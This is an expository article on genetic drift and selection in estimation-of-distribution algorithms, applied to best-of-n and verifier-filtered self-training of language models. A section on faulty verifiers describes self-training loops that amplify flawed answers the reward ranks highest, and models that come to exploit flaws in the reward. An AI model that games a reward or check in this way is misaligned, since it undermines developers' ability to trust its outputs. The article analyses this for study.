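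In LeadingOnes, changing a 0 to a 1 never lowers the score. Doerr and Zheng show that the frequency of 1s at such a bit takes at least as long to become low, in order of magnitude, as it would at a neutral bit. The time a neutral bit survives is therefore a conservative order-of-magnitude estimate of how long a useful value will remain available.

Drift can also overwhelm selection on bits that affect the score from the start. In OneMax every 1 raises the score, but in a long string each bit contributes only a little, so the winning string contains many 0s by chance. Shapiro's early paper compares selection with drift for PBIL with an elite of one. The probabilities move towards the optimum at a rate proportional to $\rho/\sqrt{L}$ and drift at a rate proportional to $\rho^2$. Selection outpaces drift only if ρ is small compared with $1/\sqrt{L}$, so a string four times as long needs a ρ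 half as large. Simulations with 16 to 256 bits followed this pattern.

### When strong drift does little harm

UMDA's failure on LeadingOnes was permanent because it used the plain refit, which puts no borders on the bit probabilities. Most theoretical work studies versions that keep each probability between borders at 1/L and 1 − 1/L, which prevents fixation. A bit whose probability has drifted to the wrong border still takes the right value in one sample out of L on average. *Runtime Analysis of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on the LeadingOnes Benchmark* (Chwiałkowski, Doerr and Krejca, 2025) notes that without borders a single wrong fixation makes the running time infinite, and that the known guarantees under strong drift hold only with borders.

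With borders, strong drift can be almost harmless. Zheng and Doerr report that UMDA solves OneMax in order $L\log L$ evaluations even when its population is only logarithmic in $L$, and that a population large enough to avoid drift does no better than that order. On LeadingOnes, small populations may even have a slight advantage. Chwiałkowski and colleagues put UMDA's best guarantee at order $L^2$ evaluations under strong drift, compared with $L^2\log L$ when drift is low.

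Doerr and Krejca describe how the search often behaves in such cases. Nearly all probabilities are at a border, so each new string is a copy of the current favourite with a few bits changed. The EDA has in effect become a slow version of a simple evolutionary algorithm that keeps one string and tries small random changes. It has lost its variety but can still improve step by step.

Zheng and Doerr (2022) knew of no problem on which strong genetic drift gave a running time of a better order of magnitude, and they recommended avoiding it. *Faster Optimization Through Genetic Drift* (Florescu, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear case where it does. The problem, Dynamic BinVal, ranks the positions in a new random order each time two strings are compared, and the string with a 1 at the first position where they differ wins. Each comparison therefore gives information about only one bit,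 while the other differing bits move at random.

For the compact genetic algorithm to avoid drift here, K must be larger than L, and the search then takes more than order $L^2$ rounds. With a much smaller K, many bits go to the wrong border, but the algorithm corrects them quickly enough that the number of rounds it needs grows only slightly faster than L. In simulations with 300 bits, runs were fastest with a K of about 30, although many bits still reached the wrong border. Preventing this required a K of about 500. With K at 6 or 7, the algorithm did not find the optimum within 200,000 rounds.

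Florescu and colleagues do not claim that strong drift is better in general, and on other problems it greatly slows the search even with borders. When Zheng and Doerr ran the compact genetic algorithm with borders on 50-bit LeadingOnes, each halving of the population below its best size typically multiplied the running time by at least ten.

UMDA does worse on DeceptiveLeadingBlocks, a variant of LeadingOnes that groups the bits into pairs. Each leading 11 scores two points, and the first pair that is not 11 scores one point if it is 00 and zero if it is 01 or 10. At ordinary selection strengths, UMDA's expected running time is at least exponential in λ as long as λ is small compared with L. On OneMax, a bit at the wrong border can recover alone, because changing it always raises the score. On DeceptiveLeadingBlocks, when drift has taken both bits of a pair to 0, changing only one lowers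 the score, so both have to change in the same sample.

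## Diversity loss from selection itself

If an EDA could draw unlimited samples, drift would disappear, but selection would still reduce diversity directly by favoring some solutions over others. The algorithm makes progress through this narrowing, but it can also stop the search too early.

### Running out of spread on a slope

Suppose each solution is a single number, larger numbers always score better, and the model is a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The EDA keeps the best half of its samples, called the elite, and refits the model to them by maximum likelihood. With unlimited samples, the elite is the upper half of the bell curve, whose mean lies $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ standard deviations above $m$. The elite's average squared distance from $m$ is still $\sigma^2$, so its variance around its own mean is $1 - 2/\pi \approx 0.36$ times the old variance.

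The standard deviation therefore shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.60$ per round. Each step is 0.80 current standard deviations long, so each is only 0.60 times as long as the one before. The total distance is a geometric series:

$$0.80\,\sigma_0\left(1 + 0.60 + 0.60^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{0.80}{1-0.60}\,\sigma_0 \approx 2.0\,\sigma_0.$$

The mean can move at most about 2.0 initial standard deviations, even if the slope continues forever, and it covers 92% of that distance in the first five rounds.

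Individual samples can land ahead of the mean, but each round makes them less likely to reach a distant, better solution, even as the average score improves. If that solution is three initial standard deviations from the start, the chance that a sample reaches it is about 1 in 740 in the first round, 1 in 7,700 in the second and 1 in 900,000 in the third.

For other selection strengths, let $z$ be the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ/λ of the area above it, and let $\varphi(z)$ be the height of the curve there. The mean moves by $d$ standard deviations per round and the variance is multiplied by $c$, where

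$$d = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\mu/\lambda}, \qquad c = 1 + zd - d^2, \qquad \text{total distance} = \frac{d}{1-\sqrt{c}}\,\sigma_0.$$

| Share kept (μ/λ) | First step ($d$) | Variance factor ($c$) | Total distance, in initial standard deviations | Rounds to cover 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.58 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 30% | 1.16 | 0.26 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.17 | 3.0 | 3 |
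| 1% | 2.67 | 0.10 | 3.9 | 2 |

Stronger selection shrinks the spread faster but takes longer steps, and on balance the search gets further. The gain is small, since keeping the best 1% of samples instead of the best 50% less than doubles the distance travelled.

Grahl, Minner and Rothlauf (2005), in *Behaviour of UMDAc algorithm with truncation selection on monotonous functions*, analysed this case for UMDAc, the version of UMDA that fits a separate Gaussian to each variable. The full proof is in Grahl's thesis, *Estimation of distribution algorithms in logistics* (2007), which also shows that the slope need not be straight. Keeping the best μ samples depends only on the order of the scores, so any function of one variable that keeps rising produces the same elite. (The thesis misprints the divisor in $d$ as 1 − μ/λ. *SN-EDA* gives the correct form.)

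González (2005), in *Contributions on Theoretical Aspects of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, proved a similar limit for an algorithm that compares random pairs of samples and keeps the better of each. In one dimension, the mean can travel about 3.2 initial standard deviations. It travels further than when the algorithm keeps the best half of the samples, because the better of two poor samples is still kept, which preserves more of the spread. In González's simulations, the mean stopped sooner when there were fewer comparisons per round, so drift made the contraction worse.

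The formula also predicts well for small populations. In *Adapted maximum-likelihood Gaussian models for numerical optimization with continuous EDAs*, Bosman, Grahl and Thierens (2007) ran an EDA with a population of 50 on a slope where lower values were better, keeping the best 30%. The first fitted Gaussian had a mean of −3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.95. From these values, the formula gives a limit of about −5.3, which is about where the run stopped.

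Bosman and colleagues point out that early tests hid this weakness by starting the search in a range centred on the optimum, so contracting towards the middle moved the population towards the right answer. The weakness appears on Rosenbrock's function, a standard test problem with a long curved valley. The population finds the valley quickly, then contracts near where it entered, far from the lowest point.

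A more faithful model can make this worse. Suppose the score is the sum of ten variables. In the elite, a low value of one variable tends to accompany high values of others, because the sum had to be high. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix captures these correlations, so its new samples have sums as tightly bunched as the elite's, and the search stops after the usual 2.0 standard deviations of the sum. A model that treats the variables as independent produces more widely spread sums, and by the same calculation its search travels about 25 standard deviations. Bosman and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in experiments with two variables, where the full-covariance EDA deteriorated faster than the independent one as they moved the starting range away from the optimum.

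The limit exists because the refit copies the elite's spread without adding to it. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies the same algebra to image-generating diffusion models repeatedly fine-tuned on selected outputs. If each round also adds a fixed amount of new variance, the spread settles above zero and the mean keeps moving at a steady rate. EDA designers get a similar effect by enlarging the fitted variance or pushing the mean further ahead.

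### Two equal peaks

If a four-bit string's score is its number of 1s or its number of 0s, whichever is larger, then 0000 and 1111 both score 4, and strings with two of each, such as 0011, have the lowest score, 2. If the elite contains 0000 and 1111 in equal numbers, UMDA sets all its probabilities back to 1/2, as it did with the matching pairs of bits. On average, only one in eight new strings is then optimal, and three in eight have the lowest score.

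With unlimited samples, UMDA would stay in this state forever because selection favors the two peaks equally. But the balance is unstable. If chance moves the probabilities toward one peak, selection then eliminates the other. For example, if chance raises every probability to 0.60, strings with more 1s become more common in the elite, and keeping the best half raises the probabilities to 0.67 in the next round, even without further sampling error.

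Peña, Lozano and Larrañaga (2005), in *Globally Multimodal Problem Optimization Via an Estimation of Distribution Algorithm*, note that problems with several global optima slow the search as well as causing it to lose solutions. Until the population settles on one peak, the search keeps combining good solutions into poor ones. Their algorithm uses a Bayesian network with a hidden variable that assigns each elite string to a cluster, so the model can represent several peaks separately. It had some success, but Doerr and Krejca observe that it did not find all of the optima on the larger test problems, which had at most six.

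A chain model like MIMIC's can learn that all four bits agree and generate only 0000 and 1111. Both strings score the same, so selection cannot favor either, and only drift can remove one, which takes on the order of μ rounds. The MIMIC runs that produced tens of thousands of optima were much shorter. In the 200-bit run that Doerr and Krejca report in detail, the elite size μ was about 1,590 and the run lasted 14 rounds, over which drift would remove less than 1% of the variance. These runs show that the model can represent many optima, but not that it would keep them indefinitely.

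An exact tie is also a special case. Suppose 1111 scores 4.01 and 0000 scores 4, and the model produces each half of the time. If the algorithm keeps the best half of an unlimited batch, the elite consists entirely of 1111, and 0000 disappears after one round. An advantage of 0.01 has the same effect as an advantage of 100, because selection uses only the ranking.

While the better kind makes up less than μ/λ of the samples, its share grows by a factor of λ/μ per round, provided that the model reproduces the shares found among the selected samples. Starting from 1%, it takes over in seven rounds if the algorithm keeps half of its samples and in two if it keeps a tenth. A graded score can therefore eliminate a nearly equal alternative even with unlimited samples, whereas a pass-or-fail score that both kinds pass would leave their shares to drift randomly.

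### Deception

A problem is deceptive if the features common among early winners lead away from the best solution. In the five-bit trap, a classic example, the string 11111 scores 5, and any other string scores 4 minus its number of 1s, so 00000 comes second with 4. If the other bits are random, a string with a 0 in a given position scores 2 on average, and one with a 1 there scores 1.375.

Suppose UMDA draws unlimited samples and keeps the best half. The first elite contains every copy of the best solution, 11111, but strings with mostly 0s outnumber them. The probability of a 1 in each position therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.35, and then to 0.19. The share of samples that are 11111 falls from 1 in 32 to 1 in 190, and then to 1 in 4,200, and the algorithm converges to 00000.

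Stronger selection can prevent this. If the algorithm keeps only the best 5%, the first elite is 62.5% 11111 and 37.5% 00000, so the probability of a 1 rises to 0.625. In the next batch, 11111 makes up 9.5% of the samples, enough to fill the elite. The search finds the optimum only if the algorithm keeps less than 6.25% of the samples, the combined starting share of 11111 and 00000.

A model that can represent all five bits together doesn't need such strong selection. Even if it keeps half of the samples, the share of 11111 doubles each round and reaches 100% after five rounds. The deception in this example comes from crediting single bits for fitness that only their combination produces.

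Strong selection is less useful when a string contains many traps. In a hundred-bit string with twenty traps, the top strings are good on average but usually have few complete blocks of 1s, so the elite again has more 0s than 1s. *On the Limitations of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm to Deception* (Lehre and Nguyen, 2019) cites this as a case where UMDA gets stuck because its probabilities fall to the lower border. A richer model can help only if some samples contain complete blocks. If complete blocks are too rare to appear in the samples, even a perfect model of the elite will lead the search away from them.

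### How much to keep

With unlimited samples, strong selection looks attractive because it climbs a slope further and faster and can escape a trap. Its main drawback is that it eliminates slightly worse alternatives sooner, including some that might have led to something better. Weak selection preserves these for longer, but it stops earlier on a slope and gives misleading features more time to spread.

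With a fixed batch size, keeping fewer samples also increases drift. If λ is 100, a neutral bit loses 2% of its variance per round when we keep 50 samples and 10% when we keep 10. Animal breeders face the same choice. *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population* explains that choosing only a few extreme parents increases the short-term response to selection but reduces the long-term response.

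Robertson (1960) calculated the long-term response to selection for traits that depend on many genes with small, additive effects. When selection on each gene is weak, the total gain is 2N times the first-generation gain, where N is the effective number of parents and each parent has two copies of every gene. An elite string has only one copy of each bit, so the corresponding factor for UMDA is μ. Selecting the best half gives a first-generation gain of 0.798 standard deviations, and selecting the best tenth gives 1.755 (University of Washington lecture notes, 2023). With λ = 100, keeping 10 strings therefore gives 2.2 times the initial gain of keeping 50, but only 44% of the eventual gain.

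This result differs from the slope table, where stronger selection always went further, because the slope calculation assumes unlimited samples, so only contraction limits the search. In Robertson's case, each gene affects the total so little that drift removes most of the variety before selection does. Which result applies depends on whether contraction or drift causes the loss.

### Telling contraction from drift

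Robertson suggested that breeders could learn about the cause of a limit by restricting the population size and seeing whether the limit moved. A dispute about DeceptiveLeadingBlocks, a problem that contains misleading pairs of bits, shows how useful such a test can be. Lehre and Nguyen proved that UMDA can take exponential time on this problem if it keeps at least 1.4% of its samples. They concluded that models with independent bits are inherently limited on deceptive problems, and suggested richer models such as MIMIC.

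Doerr and Krejca (2020), in *The Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm Copes Well With Deception and Epistasis*, disagreed and attributed the failure to drift. They proved that with an elite of order $L\ln L$ strings, and selection that keeps less than about 2.3% of the samples, UMDA very probably solves the problem in order $L^2\log L$ evaluations, while a simple evolutionary algorithm needs order $L^3$. As long as drift has not disturbed a pair of bits, about a quarter of the samples have 11 there, which is enough to fill the elite when selection reaches that pair. In their experiments, MIMIC was only slightly faster than UMDA with the same settings.

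A larger sample fixed that failure, but it would not help on the five-bit trap with half of the samples kept, because the calculation for that case already assumes unlimited samples.

A single test can mislead about whether drift or selection is causing the loss of diversity. On a problem with two equal peaks, repeated runs of UMDA end in different places, which suggests drift. But a larger sample only delays convergence on one peak, because selection enlarges whatever small lead a peak gains by chance. Lowering μ/λ by shrinking the elite strengthens both selection and drift, so a test that separates them keeps μ fixed and increases λ.

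| Test | If drift is the cause | If contraction is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Increase λ and μ together | Variety lasts longer, roughly in proportion to μ, and the final result often improves | Beyond a moderate size, the search loses variety at the same rate and stops in the same place |
| Change μ/λ by changing λ, with μ fixed | Neutral features lose variety at the same rate as before | The rate changes, and the stopping place may change too (2.0 standard deviations at 50%, 3.0 at 10%) |
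| Repeat the run from the same start with new random numbers | Runs settle on different values | Runs settle on the same values, except where equal peaks leave the choice to chance |
| Look at neutral features | They lose variety too | They keep it, unless the model has linked them to features that affect the score |

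## Best-of-n self-training written as the same loop

EDA theory applies most directly to an idealised form of self-training in which each prompt has its own distribution over answers, unaffected by training on other prompts. Each refit matches the frequencies of the kept answers exactly, as in UMDA. Real fine-tuning meets neither condition, but the idealised version gives definite predictions to compare with experiments.

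### Matching the parts

For a single prompt, an answer corresponds to a string in an EDA. The developers draw μ groups of n answers, λ = nμ in total, then keep the best answer in each group and refit the model to those μ answers. Evolutionary researchers call this tournament selection, and *Tensor Network Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (2024) lists it among the common choices for EDAs. The EDAs in the earlier examples mostly used truncation selection, which ranks all λ samples together and keeps the best μ.

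Tournament selection is weaker than truncation when both keep the same share of samples, because a mediocre answer can win a weak group. Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, predicted the strength of tournament selection from order statistics, which describe the best, second-best and so on of n random draws. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four answers averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the winners retain 49% of the variance. Truncation to the top quarter raises the average by 1.27 standard deviations and retains 24% of the variance.

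In some recipes, the elite for each prompt is a single answer. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) gives an example. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people prefer.) Each round samples 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts from the current model, then fine-tunes that model on the best response to each prompt. The batch as a whole has λ = 65,536 and μ = 2,048, but each prompt has λ = 32 and μ = 1. An exact refit to one answer gives that answer probability 1, so the idealised model would reach fixation on every prompt after one round.

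Fine-tuning normally moves a real model only part of the way, so this is an extreme case. The effective elite is also much larger for habits that span many prompts, such as a preference for algebra, because all 2,048 winners can influence them.

### Papers that already connect the two

One formal link runs through expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical method that alternates between estimating something unobserved and refitting a model by maximum likelihood. Brookes, Busia and colleagues (2019), in *A view of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms through the lens of Expectation-Maximization*, showed that a large class of EDAs are EM algorithms that use random samples, and become exact EM with unlimited samples. Singh and colleagues derived their self-training method from EM as well. In both derivations, the refit maximises

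$$\sum_i r(y_i)\,\log p(y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is a sampled solution or answer and $r(y_i)$ its score. If the score is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, this is maximum likelihood on the correct answers.

Exact EM guarantees that the expected score never falls from one round to the next, but it does not prevent a loss of variety. The guarantee is weaker for best-of-n with a graded reward, because an answer's weight then depends on the answers it is currently compared with. Brookes and colleagues note that when the weights change each round, the equivalence with EM holds only within a round.

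*Follow the Winners* (De Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) makes the most direct connection between self-training and estimation-of-distribution algorithms. It adapts the cross-entropy method to language models working on multi-step tasks. The algorithm stores recent attempts, draws small groups from them, keeps the best of each group and fine-tunes the model on those. The paper places RAFT, STaR and both versions of ReST in the same family, and points out that keeping the better of two attempts is the binary tournament used in genetic algorithms.

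On a test of question answering with a search tool, de Vries and colleagues' method got 35.5% of answers exactly right. The published figures for two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, were 32.5% and 33.6%, and they describe the results as matching within noise. This shows that an EDA-style loop can train a language model competitively. It doesn't show how many kinds of answer survive, because their aim was stable training without a second network or repeated attempts at the same task.

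The refit can change the model's prompt instead of fine-tuning its parameters. *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) follows the MIMIC loop but uses a language model to generate the candidates. After each round, the top-scoring candidates replace the examples in the prompt, which changes what the model samples next.

### Graded rewards: t rounds equal one round of best-of-n^t

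Suppose that no two answers tie and that μ is unlimited. Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than some given answer. All n answers in a group fall at or below that level with probability $u^n$, so after the refit the model produces answers up to that level with probability $u^n$. A second round raises this to the power n again, giving $u^{n^2}$, and after t rounds the probability is

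$$u^N, \qquad N = n^t.$$

A single round of best-of-N from the starting model gives exactly the same distribution.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) deliberately uses this identity. Its method trains a model to produce its own best-of-n answers in a single attempt, and the paper proposes repeating this with a small n, such as 2, to avoid the many samples a large n requires. For each winner kept per round, five rounds of best-of-4 take 20 samples in total, while the equivalent single round takes 1,024. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) justifies repeating the process on the grounds that one round makes the model only as good as best-of-n sampling from the starting model.

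The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Differentiating $u^N$ gives this ratio as $Nu^{N-1}$. The average of $\log u$ over the new model's answers is $-1/N$, so the divergence is

$$\log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For n = 4, the first five rounds look like this:

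| Rounds | N | Divergence from the start (nats) | Half of all answers come from the starting model's top | Probability of a best answer that began at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 16% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 4.2% | 15% |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 1.1% | 47% |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 0.27% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.07% | 99.997% |

After the first few rounds, each round adds about log 4, or 1.39 nats, to the divergence from the starting model. If the starting model had a million equally likely answers, a divergence of 5.93 nats would reduce the entropy to that of about 2,650 equally likely answers.

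The divergence formula assumes that no single answer has much probability. If the best answer starts at 1%, as in the last column, the divergence cannot exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats, which it reaches when the model gives only that answer. Long answers usually fit the assumption better than short ones, because any exact sequence of several hundred tokens normally has a tiny probability.

Best-of-n, like truncation selection, uses only the ranking of the scores. Suppose a reward model scores every algebra solution slightly above every trial-and-error solution, and each method starts with half of the answers. Best-of-4 leaves trial and error with 1/16 of the answers after one round and 1/65,536 after two. Trial and error disappears more slowly if the two methods' scores overlap.

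An exact refit avoids one weakness of Gaussian EDAs because it keeps the winners' long upper tail, which a Gaussian cannot represent. González's algorithm, which kept the better of each random pair, was in effect best-of-2 with a Gaussian refit, and its mean could move only about 3.2 standard deviations. If scores start on a bell curve, an exact refit moves the mean about that far after ten rounds of best-of-2 and keeps raising it, though ever more slowly.

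The equivalence does not hold when the elite is finite. If the developers draw 100 groups of four, the first round contains 400 answers. An exact refit can only reproduce the winners, so no later round can produce anything better than the best of those 400, however large $n^t$ becomes. Producing a better answer requires a larger first batch or a model that generalises from the winners to new answers.

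### Right-or-wrong verifiers: selection once, then drift

The prediction is different when the verifier only passes or fails answers. Suppose the developers keep every correct answer, samples are unlimited, and a fraction $a$ of the model's initial answers are correct. The refit divides the probability of each correct answer by $a$ and sets the rest to zero. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains in EM terms that the kept answers are samples from the model's own distribution, conditional on being correct.

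In the second round, every answer passes, so the refit returns the same distribution. If algebra was twice as common as trial and error among the correct answers at the start, it remains twice as common. Keeping only one correct answer from each group of n leads to the same result a little more slowly. With best-of-4, the share of wrong answers falls from 60% to 13% after one round and to 0.03% after two.

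Selection by a verifier therefore removes variety only by removing wrong answers. With a finite elite, however, drift continues after selection has finished. Suppose a model already answers a prompt correctly every time, using three methods with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the developers keep four answers per round. Its heterozygosity starts at

$$1 - (0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.54.$$

The first elite misses the rarest method with probability $0.9^4 = 0.66$. On average, each round multiplies heterozygosity by $1 - 1/4$, as in UMDA:

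| Round | Chance that the rarest method has gone | Chance that only one method is left | Expected heterozygosity | Share of the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 14% | 0.41 | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 32% | 0.30 | 56% |
| 3 | 80% | 47% | 0.23 | 42% |
| 4 | 83% | 60% | 0.17 | 32% |
| 5 | 85% | 70% | 0.13 | 24% |

The model's accuracy on this prompt is 100% throughout. As with a neutral bit, each method's chance of eventually being the only one left equals its starting share, so the rarest method is the one left in 10% of runs. Keeping 40 answers per round would reduce the chance of losing the rarest method in the first round to 1.5% and preserve 88% of the heterozygosity after five rounds.

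When developers keep every answer that passes, the elite is smallest for the hardest prompts. With 32 answers per prompt, about 30 pass on average when the model is right 95% of the time, but only 1.6 when it is right 5% of the time. Yao and colleagues point out that making the same number of attempts at every prompt therefore gives easy prompts a larger share of the training data. They vary the number of attempts instead, and report that training converges two to four times faster.

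In the idealised model, most of the loss of alternative solutions on a hard prompt should come in the first round. If only two of 32 answers pass, the correct solutions lose half their expected heterozygosity in that round. Every later answer passes, so the elite grows to 32 and the loss falls to about 3% per round.

### The same drift in recycled text

After the first round, the verifier has nothing left to reject, so the idealised model trains on its own unfiltered output. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* notes that perfect imitation of a model's own distribution would leave that distribution unchanged. With finite samples, the imitation is imperfect in the way Søren Riis analyses in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*.

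Riis considers a public collection of text. In each round, a share ρ of the collection gives way to μ new tokens sampled from a model of the current text. If a word has frequency p and appears k times among the new tokens, its next frequency is

$$p' = (1-\rho)\,p + \rho\,\frac{k}{\mu}.$$

This is PBIL's update for a neutral bit, with $k/\mu$ as the elite frequency. Riis's formula for the variance of $p'$, $\rho^2p(1-p)/\mu$, is also the same, so a word loses variety at the same rate as a neutral bit.

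Riis gives the chance that a new batch lacks the word as $(1-p)^\mu$, the same expression that gave 0.66 for the rarest method. As in PBIL, one batch without the word removes it permanently only if ρ = 1.

This theorem treats the tokens as independent draws. In Riis's richer models, which predict each word from the few words before it, long and distinctive contexts often disappear first. The models then fall back on shorter contexts, and their prose becomes more generic.

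### When the choice is only probably right

People choosing between outputs do not always pick the best one. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse a loop in which the probability of choosing an output from a group of n is proportional to $e^{r}$, where r is its reward. They also study loops that mix in real data, but their results for training only on the chosen outputs match the idealised model here.

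If the new model reproduces the chosen outputs exactly, its probability for an output x is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H_t(x), \qquad H_t(x) = E\!\left[\frac{n\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} e^{r(x_i)}}\right],$$

where the average is over n − 1 random rivals from the current model. The factor $H_t$ is always less than n, so no output can become more than n times as common in one round.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and n = 2. Answers A and B are equally good, with $e^r = 2$, and C is worse, with $e^r = 1$. Their starting shares are 30%, 10% and 60%. When one sample is A, the other is a good answer (A or B) 40% of the time, which gives A a factor of 1, and C 60% of the time, which gives A a factor of 4/3. A's overall factor is therefore 1.2. B's is also 1.2, and C's is 0.87. The new shares are 36%, 12% and 52%, so A is still three times as common as B.

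Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises by an amount that depends on its variance:

$$E_{t+1}[e^r] \ge E_t[e^r] + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. In the example, the average of $e^r$ rises from 1.40 to 1.48, and the guaranteed increase is 0.06. Progress therefore depends on variety in reward, and the loop uses this variety up. Since $e^r$ cannot rise above its maximum, its variance must eventually fall to zero.

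They also identify where the process ends. If the starting model gives some probability to outputs with the top reward, the loop converges to

$$p_*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{P_0(r = r_*)} \quad\text{for outputs with } r(x)=r_*,$$

and to zero for everything else. This is the starting distribution restricted to the top-reward outputs. In the example, A ends at 75% and B at 25%. A verifier reaches the same kind of limit in one round, whereas a graded reward with a unique best answer leaves only that answer. *Evolutionary Computation* describes similar convergence results for EDAs with large populations. All of these results leave out drift, which would eventually remove either A or B if the elite were finite.

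As n becomes very large, t rounds multiply each starting probability by $e^{t\,r(x)}$, then rescale the results to sum to 1. RLHF has the same solution when it maximises the reward minus 1/t times the KL divergence from the starting model. Each further round of training on chosen outputs therefore has the same effect as reducing the KL penalty.

The size of a reward difference matters here, unlike in strict best-of-n. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) puts a limit on how long a worse output can last. With groups of four, rewards on a scale from −1 to 1 and a choice-sharpness setting of 1, a reward disadvantage of 0.1 reduces an output's odds against the better one by at least 2.7% per round, so the odds halve within 25 rounds. The paper also proves that, under a fixed preference, the model stops changing only when all its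 remaining outputs have equal reward.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on a model that generates small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model collapsed to airplanes, as intended. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the class proportions became increasingly uneven, even though this reward favoured no class explicitly.

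Drift cannot explain much of this unevenness, because an elite of 2,500 would lose only about 0.4% of its heterozygosity through drift in ten rounds. Three independent runs also gave similar curves, as expected under selection but not drift. The likely cause is that the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so a reward meant to measure quality also favored those classes.

### What a faulty verifier does

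If a verifier always passes a certain kind of wrong answer, the loop treats those answers as correct. Suppose 2% of a model's answers to a hard prompt are sound, 3% reach the right result by faulty reasoning, and the verifier checks only the result. After one round with unlimited samples, every answer passes but 60% are faulty, and later rounds don't correct this. With a finite elite, drift eventually eliminates the sound answers in 60% of runs. On an easy prompt, the same 3% would do little harm because many more of the answers would be sound.

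Random mistakes by the verifier are much less serious, provided they are independent from one check to the next. Suppose 60% of answers are wrong, each wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing, and right answers always pass. The share of wrong answers falls to 13% after one round and 1.5% after two, because wrong answers must pass again in every round.

Rejecting good answers can also reduce variety. If one correct method passes 90% of the time and another always passes, selection favors the second. When each starts with half of the answers, the first falls to 37% after five rounds and 11% after twenty, even with unlimited samples. A verifier that sometimes rejects correct answers written in unusual notation could have this effect.

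With a graded reward, the loop makes an error more likely if it earns the top score. Suppose a flawed answer starts with a probability of 0.1% and the reward model ranks it above all others. One round of best-of-4 raises its probability to only 0.4%, which developers could easily miss. After five rounds it reaches 64%, and after six, 98%. Sessa and colleagues similarly warn that too large an N eventually leads a model to exploit flaws in the reward.

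Errors that barely affect a single round can change the final result. If A and B are equally good, a tiny error in A's favour eventually eliminates B. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that the loop is unstable under bounded reward errors when it trains only on chosen outputs, though mixing in enough reference data can make it stable.

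In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that STaR's answer hints substantially increased the number of solutions that had incorrect reasoning but a correct result. Yao and colleagues found that models given the answer often wrote faulty reasoning and then stated the correct result. Checking only the final result would admit all of these solutions to the elite.

If the selection rule keeps a fixed number of attempts, failures can join the elite even when the verifier makes no mistakes. In one experiment on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, de Vries and colleagues kept three of every five attempts. The success rate rose to about 40% and then collapsed. They explain that when a group had fewer than three successes, failures filled the remaining places and the model learned to imitate them, and that a lower success rate made this more likely. Keeping one or two of the five attempts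 worked well.

Dilution alone does not explain the collapse. At a 40% success rate, about 68% of random groups of five contain fewer than three successes, but on average 63% of the kept attempts would still be successes, so an exact refit to them would have improved the model. De Vries and colleagues attribute the collapse to a finite-sample effect. Larger batches and a larger store of past attempts reduce this effect but also slow learning.

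## What experiments on repeated self-training have found

With a right-or-wrong verifier, the idealised loop quickly removes wrong answers and then slowly loses correct solutions by chance, fastest on prompts where few answers pass. Few studies count the kinds of correct solution that survive, so most of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If self-training makes rare solutions rarer, the trained model should solve more problems than its starting model when both get a few attempts per problem, and fewer when both get many.

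### A few attempts or many

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) found that a self-trained model solved more tasks than its base model within eight attempts (pass@8) but fewer within 64 (pass@64). This happened in all four training runs. The model, a Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, saw two examples of a text transformation, such as a change to the format of a date, and had to write a short program that performed it. In each round, the current model attempted new tasks, an exact checker kept the programs that worked, and the next model trained only on that round's programs. On the easier of two test sets, the first model solved 46.7% of tasks within eight attempts, and the next two rounds added 6.4 and 2.3 percentage points.

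The same training can raise average pass@k at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose training raises the success rate per attempt from 5% to 20% on one problem and lowers it from 3% to 0.5% on another. Average pass@8 then rises from 28% to 44%, while average pass@64 falls from 91% to 64%.

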